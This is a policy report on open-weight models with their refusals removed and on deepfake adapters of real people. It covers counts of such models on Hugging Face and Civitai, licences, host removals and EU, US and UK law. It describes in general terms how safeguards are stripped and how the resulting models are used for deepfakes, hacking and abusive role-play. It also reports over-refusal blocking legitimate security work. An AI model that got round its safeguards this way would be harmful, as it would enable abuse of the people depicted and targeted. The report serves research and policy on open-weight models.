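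Producers and redistributors are mostly different accounts. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one model, and at least 1,011 accounts that redistributed other people's work. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Three accounts made 52% of all compressed copies. Some take requests from the public and automate much of the work, so a copy may appear because one user asked for it.

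Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies are unevenly distributed. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Popular models therefore have many copies, while an obscure one may have none and can disappear when its maker deletes it.

Lin and colleagues also searched five other sites for the same authors and model names, and found 3,826 of their 11,598 models (33%) on at least one of them. Two of the sites, OpenCSG and ModelScope, held nearly all of these. The true share may be higher, because searching by name misses renamed copies.

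After 10a Labs had collected its data, one of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 model copies. 10a Labs states that these models persist elsewhere, which is likely for most of them, but gives no count. Searching for each of the 936 on other accounts and sites would show how well copying keeps models available after a removal.

Copying also seems to decide which models people build on. The number of new applications on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, began to rise in mid-2025, several months before the production of originals jumped. 10a Labs links the rise to a registry that makes models easy to install, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. The timing fits, but open-weight models also improved in many other ways in 2025. One family of refusal-removed models, which the registry offers by default, is used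 in 30% of the applications.

### Models of real people

For image models, the best count is of adapters that reproduce a particular person's appearance. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) call any model meant to depict an identifiable person a deepfake model, whether or not the pictures are sexual. They used Civitai's own data service to collect every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader. They found 34,439 such models from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, with 14,908,183 downloads in total, and 80% were tagged LoRA.

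Almost all the people depicted are women. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depict a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the people in these models work in film, television or music, but 14 perform in adult films and 13 are internet personalities. The 100 models account for only about a tenth of downloads, so demand extends far beyond a few celebrities. More than a thousand models have Instagram-related tags, and one of these depicts a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

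Tags are a rough guide, so Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 models by hand. They chose models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name and excluded those with very few downloads. On Civitai they considered only LoRA adapters.

| Site and base model | Models examined | Made to depict a real person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Civitai, FLUX | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |
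| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Hugging Face, FLUX | 1,286 | 186 (14%) |

Of the roughly 2,080 models of real people, 96% depicted women, and those models accounted for 98% of the group's downloads on Civitai. Uploads of models of real people jumped when FLUX came out in August 2024, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest this was because FLUX made better pictures and was easier to fine-tune. In December 2024, 44% of the newly uploaded FLUX adapters in the sample depicted a real person.

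It is much less certain how many of these models are used to make sexual pictures. Of the models tagged "Celebrity", 14.5% also had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid the more explicit words, and a model without such a tag may produce the same pictures. Hawkins and colleagues couldn't check this because they generated no images, which would have meant making deepfakes of people who had not agreed to it.

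### Paid requests

Paid requests for models show demand from people other than the models' makers, which uploads alone do not. Civitai lets users offer its virtual currency, which costs a dollar per thousand units, for content that others compete to supply. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests, dated 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. Most sought LoRA adapters, which a buyer can use to generate any number of pictures. When the data were collected, 84.1% of the requests had led to an award, 14.4% had expired without one, and the rest were still open.

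Ghosh and colleagues classed a request as adult if Civitai had rated any of its example images "R" or higher, a range that starts at partial nudity and graphic violence. By this measure, 43% of requests were adult. In 17% of requests, at least one image had the most explicit rating. The adult share grew over the period to more than half.

A language model then searched for requests to depict real people, and a person reviewed the results. This confirmed 323 requests, or just under 7%, mostly for female celebrities. Only 24 of them came from the requests with adult example images. That count is probably too low, because the language model refused to process very explicit pictures, so Ghosh and colleagues could give it only the titles and descriptions of those requests. It would have missed any that identified a real person only through a photograph.

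Activity was uneven here too, with a fifth of the requesters posting about half of all requests. Requests for real people were even more concentrated. Hawkins and colleagues found a similar pattern among uploaders. One account had published 975 of the models tagged "Celebrity", while half of the 2,804 uploaders had published just one.

### From downloads to uses

A single download may lead to thousands of pictures or none, and some downloads are automated. One widely used program for running language models fetches a small, old model whenever its developers test their code, which raises that model's download count even though nobody reads its output. Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only one download per user per day and, in some analyses, ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. They still regard downloads as "at best proxies for real usage", and the other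 studies use public counts that have been cleaned less.

Hugging Face publishes a model's downloads for the past month, while Civitai publishes them for the model's whole lifetime, so these counts can't be used to compare the popularity of deepfake models on the two sites.

Surveys of public repositories miss models that people fine-tune and keep at home or share privately. Lin and colleagues therefore call their total a lower bound, which would be right if every model they counted belonged there. But keyword searches also catch models whose makers use the usual words innocently, and miss models whose makers avoid those words. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, the classifier mistook a Meta model for one with its refusals removed, apparently because its description included a warning that the output might be unpredictable.

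Applications are a step closer to use than uploaded models, because someone has built something with the model. Both studies of refusal-removed models searched GitHub for applications. 10a Labs found 1,643 that used or recommended such a model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues found 229, judged most of them benign and classed 14 (6%) as malicious.

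The later date may explain part of this difference, but the categories probably explain more. 10a Labs had no category for harmless applications, so even a program that summarises documents could at best be classed as ambiguous. A language model seems to have done most of 10a Labs' sorting, whereas two security professionals read Lin and colleagues' applications. All 14 applications that the two professionals counted as malicious were for role-play or storytelling that they classed as not safe for work. One imitates Hitler, but many people would not call an erotic story about fictional adults malicious. Either percentage could therefore mislead if quoted without its definition.

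Most of these applications also have few followers. The 1,643 that 10a Labs found had just over 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in total, an average of seven each.

### Documented legitimate uses

R1 1776 is still the clearest example of a legitimate model with refusals removed, because Perplexity stated the model's purpose and outside researchers could test it. Few other modified models are as well documented.

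There is reasonable evidence of what ordinary programs are for, but hardly any of how they are used. According to Lin and colleagues, most of the 229 applications on GitHub run on the user's own computer and do things like chat, process documents, provide a voice assistant or give medical advice. In 10a Labs' larger collection, 37% are general chatbots and 16% process documents. A developer might choose a refusal-removed model for these jobs because an ordinary one refuses to process, for example, a court file about an assault, but neither study asked the developers why they chose their models.

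10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools, which are harder to classify. Professionals who test a company's defences use the same techniques as criminals, but with permission, and a model that won't discuss attacks is of little help to them. Some companies publish models fine-tuned for security work and sell access to them. Nobody can tell from the published files who the customers are, so the counts don't separate defenders from attackers.

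Many image models have ordinary uses, but these uses are poorly described. More than three quarters of the Civitai adapters that Hawkins and colleagues labelled neither depicted a real person nor advertised sexual content, judging by their names and descriptions. Nobody counted what these adapters were for. The categories that Ghosh and colleagues used for the paid requests suggest some possibilities, including fictional characters, clothes, scenery, artistic styles, logos and T-shirt designs.

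### Documented harm

The evidence of harm is strongest for models of real people. The adapters are public, many carry the person's name, and Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined. This is sufficient evidence for anyone who thinks making a person's likeness available in this way is wrong in itself. The Ghosh study also found that people pay for this.

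Surveys that Hawkins and colleagues cite show that sexual deepfakes do harm beyond model repositories. In one, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In another, 13% of British teenagers had had some experience of a sexual deepfake. But the surveys don't identify the software used, and such images can also come from apps that need no fine-tuning. A link between a particular adapter and a particular victim is plausible, but these figures don't establish one.

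For language models, the most serious case is a commercial role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues learned from its users' discussions that it ran on two refusal-removed models under other names. They cite a press report, based on hacked data, which found that the service offered role-play involving the sexual abuse of children. The service has rules against this and has begun to delete such material. This is evidence of real use, but only by one company. Lin and colleagues also identified 52 web applications that ran on models from their collection, of which 37 offered role-play with adult content and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

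Evidence of other crime is weaker. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that referred to models in their collection. Twenty promoted applications, and the others explained how to set up one's own. The listings show interest and an intention to sell, but advertisements for criminal tools are not reliable evidence of what the tools can do. 10a Labs classed its 411 malicious applications by what they were built to do, so they are also unreliable evidence of capability. Only nine were dedicated malware generators.

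It is also unclear how much of this depends on removing refusals. Sellers on the forums claimed that two of their products ran on GPT-J-6B, a pretrained model that had no safeguards to remove because it predates the common practice of training open-weight models to refuse.

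## Licences, hosting rules and laws on modified models

No safeguard built into a model's weights has yet withstood determined fine-tuning, so control after release depends mostly on developers, hosting websites and governments. Developers choose what to publish and on what terms, websites choose which files to host, and governments can punish some uses or some tools. How much each can do depends on where the model is running and whether the people responsible can be found.

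### Choosing what to release

Developers have the most control over a model before they publish it. They can offer it only as a service, or publish a smaller version and keep the larger one. A person close to Meta, quoted in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, said that the company assesses its open models before release and withholds any version it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk, unless it finds sufficient mitigation. OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss served a similar purpose. Both companies set these procedures themselves and can change them.

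In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps and watches what happens after each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. If serious misuse had appeared, the company could have withheld the larger versions but could not have recalled the ones it had already published.

Gated access requires people to identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download a model. Meta used it in February 2023 for the first LLaMA model, which it offered to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub removed a program that helped people download the files, but by then many people had copies.

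A gate only controls who gets the model from the developer. It deters casual users and gives the developer a record of who accepted the terms. But anyone who gets through can re-upload the model without a gate from another account, and the developer will have no record of who downloads that copy.

### What licences forbid

Many developers attach conditions to the models they publish. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 allows people to modify and redistribute the model, but its acceptable-use policy forbids certain uses and the intentional removal of safety measures. Google's terms for Gemma 3 forbid similar uses and require anyone who distributes a modified version to impose the same restrictions on recipients. Meta and Google can each end the licence of anyone who breaks their terms, and that person must then delete the model. Black Forest Labs' licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to run filters.

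Other models come with hardly any conditions. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the model, and Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models under the same licence. Whether removing a model's refusals breaks its licence therefore depends on the original model. Doing so appears to violate Meta's terms for Llama 3.3 but doesn't violate the licence of most Qwen models. Roughly half of new refusal-removed repositories are based on models from Chinese developers, mainly Qwen, so stricter enforcement of existing licences would leave many of them unaffected.

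There appears to be no public case of a developer suing the maker of a refusal-removed model for breach of licence. Developers may have complained privately to hosts, but nobody has published a count. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. When the Financial Times asked Google about a modified Gemma 3, the company called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to its safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment.

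Developers have several reasons not to enforce their licences. They may not know that a violation has happened. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes companies that publish weights as having "no idea how they're being used". A public upload is easier to find, but the uploader may use a pseudonym and live in another country. A lawsuit could also take years, even over a quick modification. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes.

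A model licence usually relies on copyright, contract or both. Copyright protects human creative work, and courts have not yet settled whether it covers a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by a training program. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads a compressed copy from a stranger's account may never have seen the original terms.

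Licences probably matter most to companies that sell products under their own names. These companies have lawyers, customers who ask questions and assets to lose, so they have more reason than a pseudonymous uploader to obey even a licence that might fail in court.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

When a developer ends a licence, the user must delete the model, but the developer has no way to delete it for them. A downloaded model runs without the developer's permission or an internet connection. Old copies keep working even if the developer deletes its own page or publishes a corrected version.

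In its Gemma 3 terms, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it believes someone has broken them. Google could do that on a service it runs, but it has no connection to a copy on an offline laptop.

A developer would also have little time to act. The creator of the removal tool said he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. Even if Google had objected at once and he had deleted his version, anyone with the original file and the same tool could have made another. A recall would need the cooperation of everyone who holds either version, including people the developer can't identify.

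Releasing a better model doesn't take the old one out of circulation either, but it may draw users away, since older open-weight models lose much of their appeal as newer ones appear. The developer decides how the newer model behaves when it is published. Users switch slowly, though, and the switch helps little if the old model is already good enough for the harmful purpose.

### Hugging Face's rules and removals

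A host can delete a file from its site, close an account, require visitors to log in or switch off an online demonstration, none of which a developer can do. Hugging Face was still working out its rules for using these powers in 2022, when a user published a language model fine-tuned on posts from an abusive message board. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment but was prepared to keep the model online if its maker added warnings and disabled the features that let people try it or deploy it with one click. The site later blocked all downloads of the model.

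Hugging Face's written content policy now requires uploaders to act in advance to reduce the risk that others will use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and clear violations are "subject to immediate action", as ConductAtlas quotes the policy. The policy also forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent".

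Removing a model's refusals is hard to reconcile with a duty to reduce misuse, since refusals help stop language models from writing terrorist propaganda. Yet Hugging Face still hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (November 2026) that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. That July, more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

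The description seems to have mattered. A page that advertises a model for attacks is direct evidence of its purpose, whereas "uncensored" could equally describe a model for novelists, security testers or people tired of over-refusal. A rule based on stated purpose doesn't restrict those users, but it is easy to evade because two uploaders can publish identical weights and only the one who openly describes a harmful purpose will have the page removed.

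GitHub forbids projects that are designed for or promote making terrorist propaganda, child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges projects partly by how they are configured and marketed. When the Financial Times asked about software that removes refusals from models, GitHub replied that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that people could use to develop malware, because of the code's "educational value" and its benefit to security workers.

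Adapters that undress a particular person have a much less ambiguous purpose. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had published more than a dozen LoRA adapters explicitly intended for deepfake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. None of the adapters was behind an age check, and Transformer considered all of them violations of Hugging Face's policy.

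The same investigation followed up Transformer's earlier *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which had found adapters for sexual images of female celebrities. Hugging Face had since deleted some of them, including a model for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Most of the users identified earlier still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. The company therefore does remove files when journalists point them out, but these cases don't show how many it finds by itself, because reporters tend to write about the ones it missed.

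A host has much more control over models that run on its own machines. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything. AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit, counted 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. The host could check every request to a Space and every picture it produces, as a company does with a model it offers as a service.

According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026), only 3% of the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics audited checked their output. When the researchers asked nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces to undress a computer-generated woman, seven did. The researchers also put up their own editing page, which recorded requests but produced no pictures. It received 1,081 requests within a week, and 73% were sexual, although nothing marked the page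 as being for adult content. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

One decoy page can't represent all Spaces, and some people may have looked for a new Space because they found others blocked. But the experiment recorded what people asked for, which download counts don't show. It also showed that Hugging Face could intervene on its own servers without recalling any models, because a filter there works whether or not the weights are public.

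The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Stokel-Walker argues that this makes the policy's application more pressing. Nvidia profits when people run models on their own hardware, so it has a reason to keep the site open and popular. It also has more to lose from regulators than a smaller owner would, because it is very large and does business in every major market. It is not yet clear which of these will influence Nvidia more.

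### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai long allowed models of real people but banned sexual pictures of them. In May 2025 it announced that it would remove the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the change to pressure from payment processors.

A payment processor has no access to the models, but it can demand new rules as a condition of doing business with a site that sells subscriptions or virtual currency, because the site depends on card payments. No court or legislature has to be involved. A site that hosts files for free and earns its income from business customers is much less vulnerable to this pressure.

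Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before removing their models. Users had already begun to organise an archive, downloading models and reuploading them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. If the two counts cover roughly the same kind of model, the archive held about one in seven of them.

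That comparison is crude, because some people probably saved models privately or put them on other sites, and the archivists may have favoured the most popular ones. Still, it suggests that a ban by one host can make a large share of models harder to find, even if it doesn't eliminate them. Someone who wants images of an obscure acquaintance is also less likely to find a ready-made adapter in an archive, but could still train one.

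### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally whoever develops the model and makes it available in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video. If a developer uploads such a model to a repository run by someone else, the provider is still the developer rather than the repository.

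According to the European Commission, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it differs significantly from the original in generality, capability or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission suggests a numerical indicator, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much training computation as the original model did.

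For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a company that fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words:

| Quantity | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
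| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The company's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The company's computation is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000, or 50,000 if it goes through the data ten times instead of once. A LoRA adapter needs somewhat less computation than the formula suggests, and a direct edit that removes refusals may involve almost no training.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A model with 8 billion parameters would reach it after training on roughly 700 billion tokens, still 70,000 times the company's data.

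The Commission measures computation because every modifier can estimate it, and because a modification large enough to meet the criterion will probably have used a lot of new data and changed what the model can do. Setting the threshold relative to the computation used to train the original model also treats large and small models alike, because each training token takes more computation in a larger model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

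But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's refusals have changed, because a short round of fine-tuning can alter them greatly. The written test mentions systemic risk and the guidelines aren't binding, so the European Commission could in principle decide that a modification to a very capable model was significant even if it used little computation. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this seem unlikely, since it states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold.

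A modifier who passed the threshold would have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties cover only the modification, and for an ordinary model they don't include restoring refusals. Requirements to assess and reduce risk apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about a fourteenth of that. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission and meet the risk requirements.

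In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. The developer presumably can foresee the effects of the many smaller modifications. On this reading, the maker of a very capable open-weight model should include in its pre-release risk assessment the possibility that others will cheaply remove the model's refusals, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The guidelines don't state this as a separate rule.

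EU law exempts providers of models with a free and open-source licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. It doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to get separate permission, as Llama's licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Developers can still include proportionate safety terms against uses that would seriously endanger the public or fundamental rights, such as weapons work.

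The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their availability in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers affect providers, but the one-third guideline usually doesn't count a hobbyist as a provider for publishing a model whose refusals were removed with a few hours of training.

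### Laws on images and the tools that make them

Laws against particular images or tools can reach people whom the rules on model providers miss. They differ mainly in the point at which they apply:

| Law | What it covers | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, new prohibitions | AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | those who supply the systems and those who use them |
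| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | publication of intimate images without consent, including generated ones | people who publish them, and platforms that receive a removal request |
| UK offence on image generators | tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse material | people who make, adapt, possess or supply them |

The EU prohibitions are the newest to apply. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include them. The Council, which represents member governments, added a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

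The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and given for that particular generation or manipulation, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Agreeing to appear in an advertisement is therefore not consent to an intimate image. An alteration doesn't count as manipulation unless it exposes more of the body or changes the nature of a sexual act, so cropping or brightening an existing picture wouldn't break the rule.

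A supplier can break the law by putting a system on the market for the purpose of making such material, or by putting one on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law also covers people and organisations that deploy a system to make the material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards expected.

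The AI Act's prohibitions plainly cover a website that undresses people in uploaded photographs, and a general image service that does nothing to prevent such use. It is less clear whether they cover a LoRA adapter offered as a file, because they concern AI systems. The Act distinguishes a system from a model, which is usually one component of a system, and an adapter isn't a complete model. A Space where visitors type a request and get a picture looks much more like a system than the adapter behind it does.

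Downloadable image software raises another difficulty because users can remove its safeguards. The developer may have done enough if "reasonable" means reasonable at the time of release, but there may be no available method that qualifies if it means effective against users who modify their copy. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the prohibitions until 8 January 2027, and the final version may settle some of these questions.

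The AI Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. Whether making such images privately is a crime therefore depends largely on national criminal law.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the prohibitions, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can also complain to the authorities or go to court. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, and none went to a model repository.

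UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, says a German think tank found nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators required by the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the missing regulators could delay enforcement for longer.

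The American law applies later, once an image is published. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces that duty.

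This helps a person who finds a fake picture of herself on a social network, but she has to learn of each image first. It also doesn't require a repository to delete the adapter that produced the picture, so others can still use it to make more. Transformer reported in June 2026 that neither the US nor the UK had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making such images, though British legislation to ban the tools had passed and was awaiting implementation.

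The British offence on child abuse image generators, part of the government's crime and policing legislation, comes closest to covering a modified model itself. It applies to people who make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse material, and it carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused published a picture. Because possession is enough, the offence can also apply to a copy on a private computer, where the developer's licence and the host's rules no longer have any practical effect.

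The offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for, so it wouldn't cover an image model that can be misused in this way but that nobody has adapted for it. An adapter trained on abuse images would be relatively easy to classify. Where a model's purpose is less clear from the file itself, prosecutors would probably need other evidence, such as the model's description, its maker's messages or the pictures stored beside it.

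## Who should decide what a model refuses

Few people in this debate would object to the British offence of possessing a tool made to create child abuse images, which applies even on a private computer. People disagree about the many lawful requests that developers train models to refuse, and about whether developers should publish very capable models when anyone can remove the refusals. These disagreements are partly about facts, such as how much a model adds to what a criminal can already do, and partly about values, such as how much risk to strangers one person's freedom can justify.

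### The case for the user

Eric Hartford, who makes language models with refusals removed, argues from ownership in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. His toaster, car, lighter and knife do what he wants, and he thinks a model on his own computer should too. He adds that users are responsible for what they do with the output. His argument rests on the value judgement that an adult who owns a tool may decide how it behaves. This is most persuasive when a bad choice hurts only the owner. His car example also supports the other side, because drivers need a licence since bad driving injures other people.

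In an NPR report carried by WXXI News, the creator of the removal tool described earlier complained that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He called AI a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a more cautious version of this argument. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say, even though people increasingly get information through such models, as they do through social media platforms. Open weights let other people set different limits.

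A few companies train most of the widely used models, but whether many sets of limits are better than one carefully chosen set is a question of value. The search-engine comparison is also open to a factual objection, because a model can encourage a user in a way that a list of search results doesn't. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some models with their refusals removed cheerfully encourage a user who proposes building a bomb, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. Hunter was describing what he had seen models write, and nobody has measured how often such encouragement changes what a person does.

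Hartford's cultural argument is that the models of 2023 had learned their refusals from ChatGPT's output, along with American popular culture and a progressive political bias. He wants Christians, Muslims, Democrats, Republicans and every other group to have a model of their own. The claim about bias is empirical, but his only evidence for it is his own observation. A reader commenting on the essay asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer, and whether removing the bias would simply replace it with his own. This is a good objection to calling any modified model neutral, but a weaker one to letting groups choose, since a choice matters more if no version is neutral.

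Hartford also argues that people need an instruction-following model without refusals as a base for building their own limits. R1 1776 counts against this technical claim, because Perplexity changed the political behaviour of a model that already had refusals.

His most practical argument is that refusals obstruct legitimate work. A novelist may need a model to portray a murderer realistically, and a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal may get the same refusal as a poisoner. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that used unfiltered models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Refusals can also hinder the victim of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model in its response, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according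 to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

These cases show that some refusals have a downside, but not that removing all refusals is the best remedy. A developer can also train a model to distinguish the nurse from the poisoner more often, and tests of over-refusal exist for this purpose. Hartford thinks that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. He objects to refusals in models that people run themselves, where no company's reputation or legal liability is at stake.

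### The case for limits

The user's right to choose can't settle cases such as sexual deepfakes or bomb-making, because the people harmed never agreed to the risk. Almost everyone accepts this principle, but people disagree about how often open-weight models lead to such harm and how much legitimate use is worth giving up to prevent it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, commissioned by the British government, says that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is about a highly motivated minority. But people in that minority don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. A hosted service can exclude some of these groups,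 but publishing the weights gives all of them access. A professional team can then remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download.

Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the main concern is misuse by well-resourced groups. This barrier doesn't apply to image models small enough for a laptop.

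The other argument is that a release is permanent. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that waits can still publish later, so waiting is the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may need a model it can run itself, and it can't recover a year spent without one. The creator of the removal tool objects more broadly that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. This combines a political prediction with a judgement that concentrated power is worse than widespread misuse. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also fears permanent concentrations of power. But in *Our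 position on open-weights models* (2026), he writes that his main worry is authoritarian governments with superior AI, and that whether they publish their models is irrelevant to that worry. If he is right, open weights would do little to prevent the most extreme concentration of power.

Responsibility is harder to assign once a model is public. In a joint paper reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies that openness alone doesn't determine risk, and that whoever runs an open-weight model may have to supply the safeguards. This fits Hartford's view that control and responsibility go together. Holding the operator responsible works for a bank that has a security department and that customers and regulators can find, but it works badly for an anonymous user. According to the international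 report, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

### What one more release adds

Someone who wants to make a weapon or defraud a pensioner already has search engines, libraries and other AI models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging a release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk to society with the release − risk to society without it

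Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. The assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list, six were incomplete. They conclude that those six studies hadn't shown an increase in risk, though there may have been one.

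In preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models as well. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned model makes them easy for people without skill to create, and the victims have few defences. Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping the spread of general image models was no longer feasible, but that a crackdown on models tailored to making these images was feasible and warranted.

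The second judgement has held up well, given what later surveys found on Civitai and Hugging Face. The first depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI put the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become public without the same safeguards.

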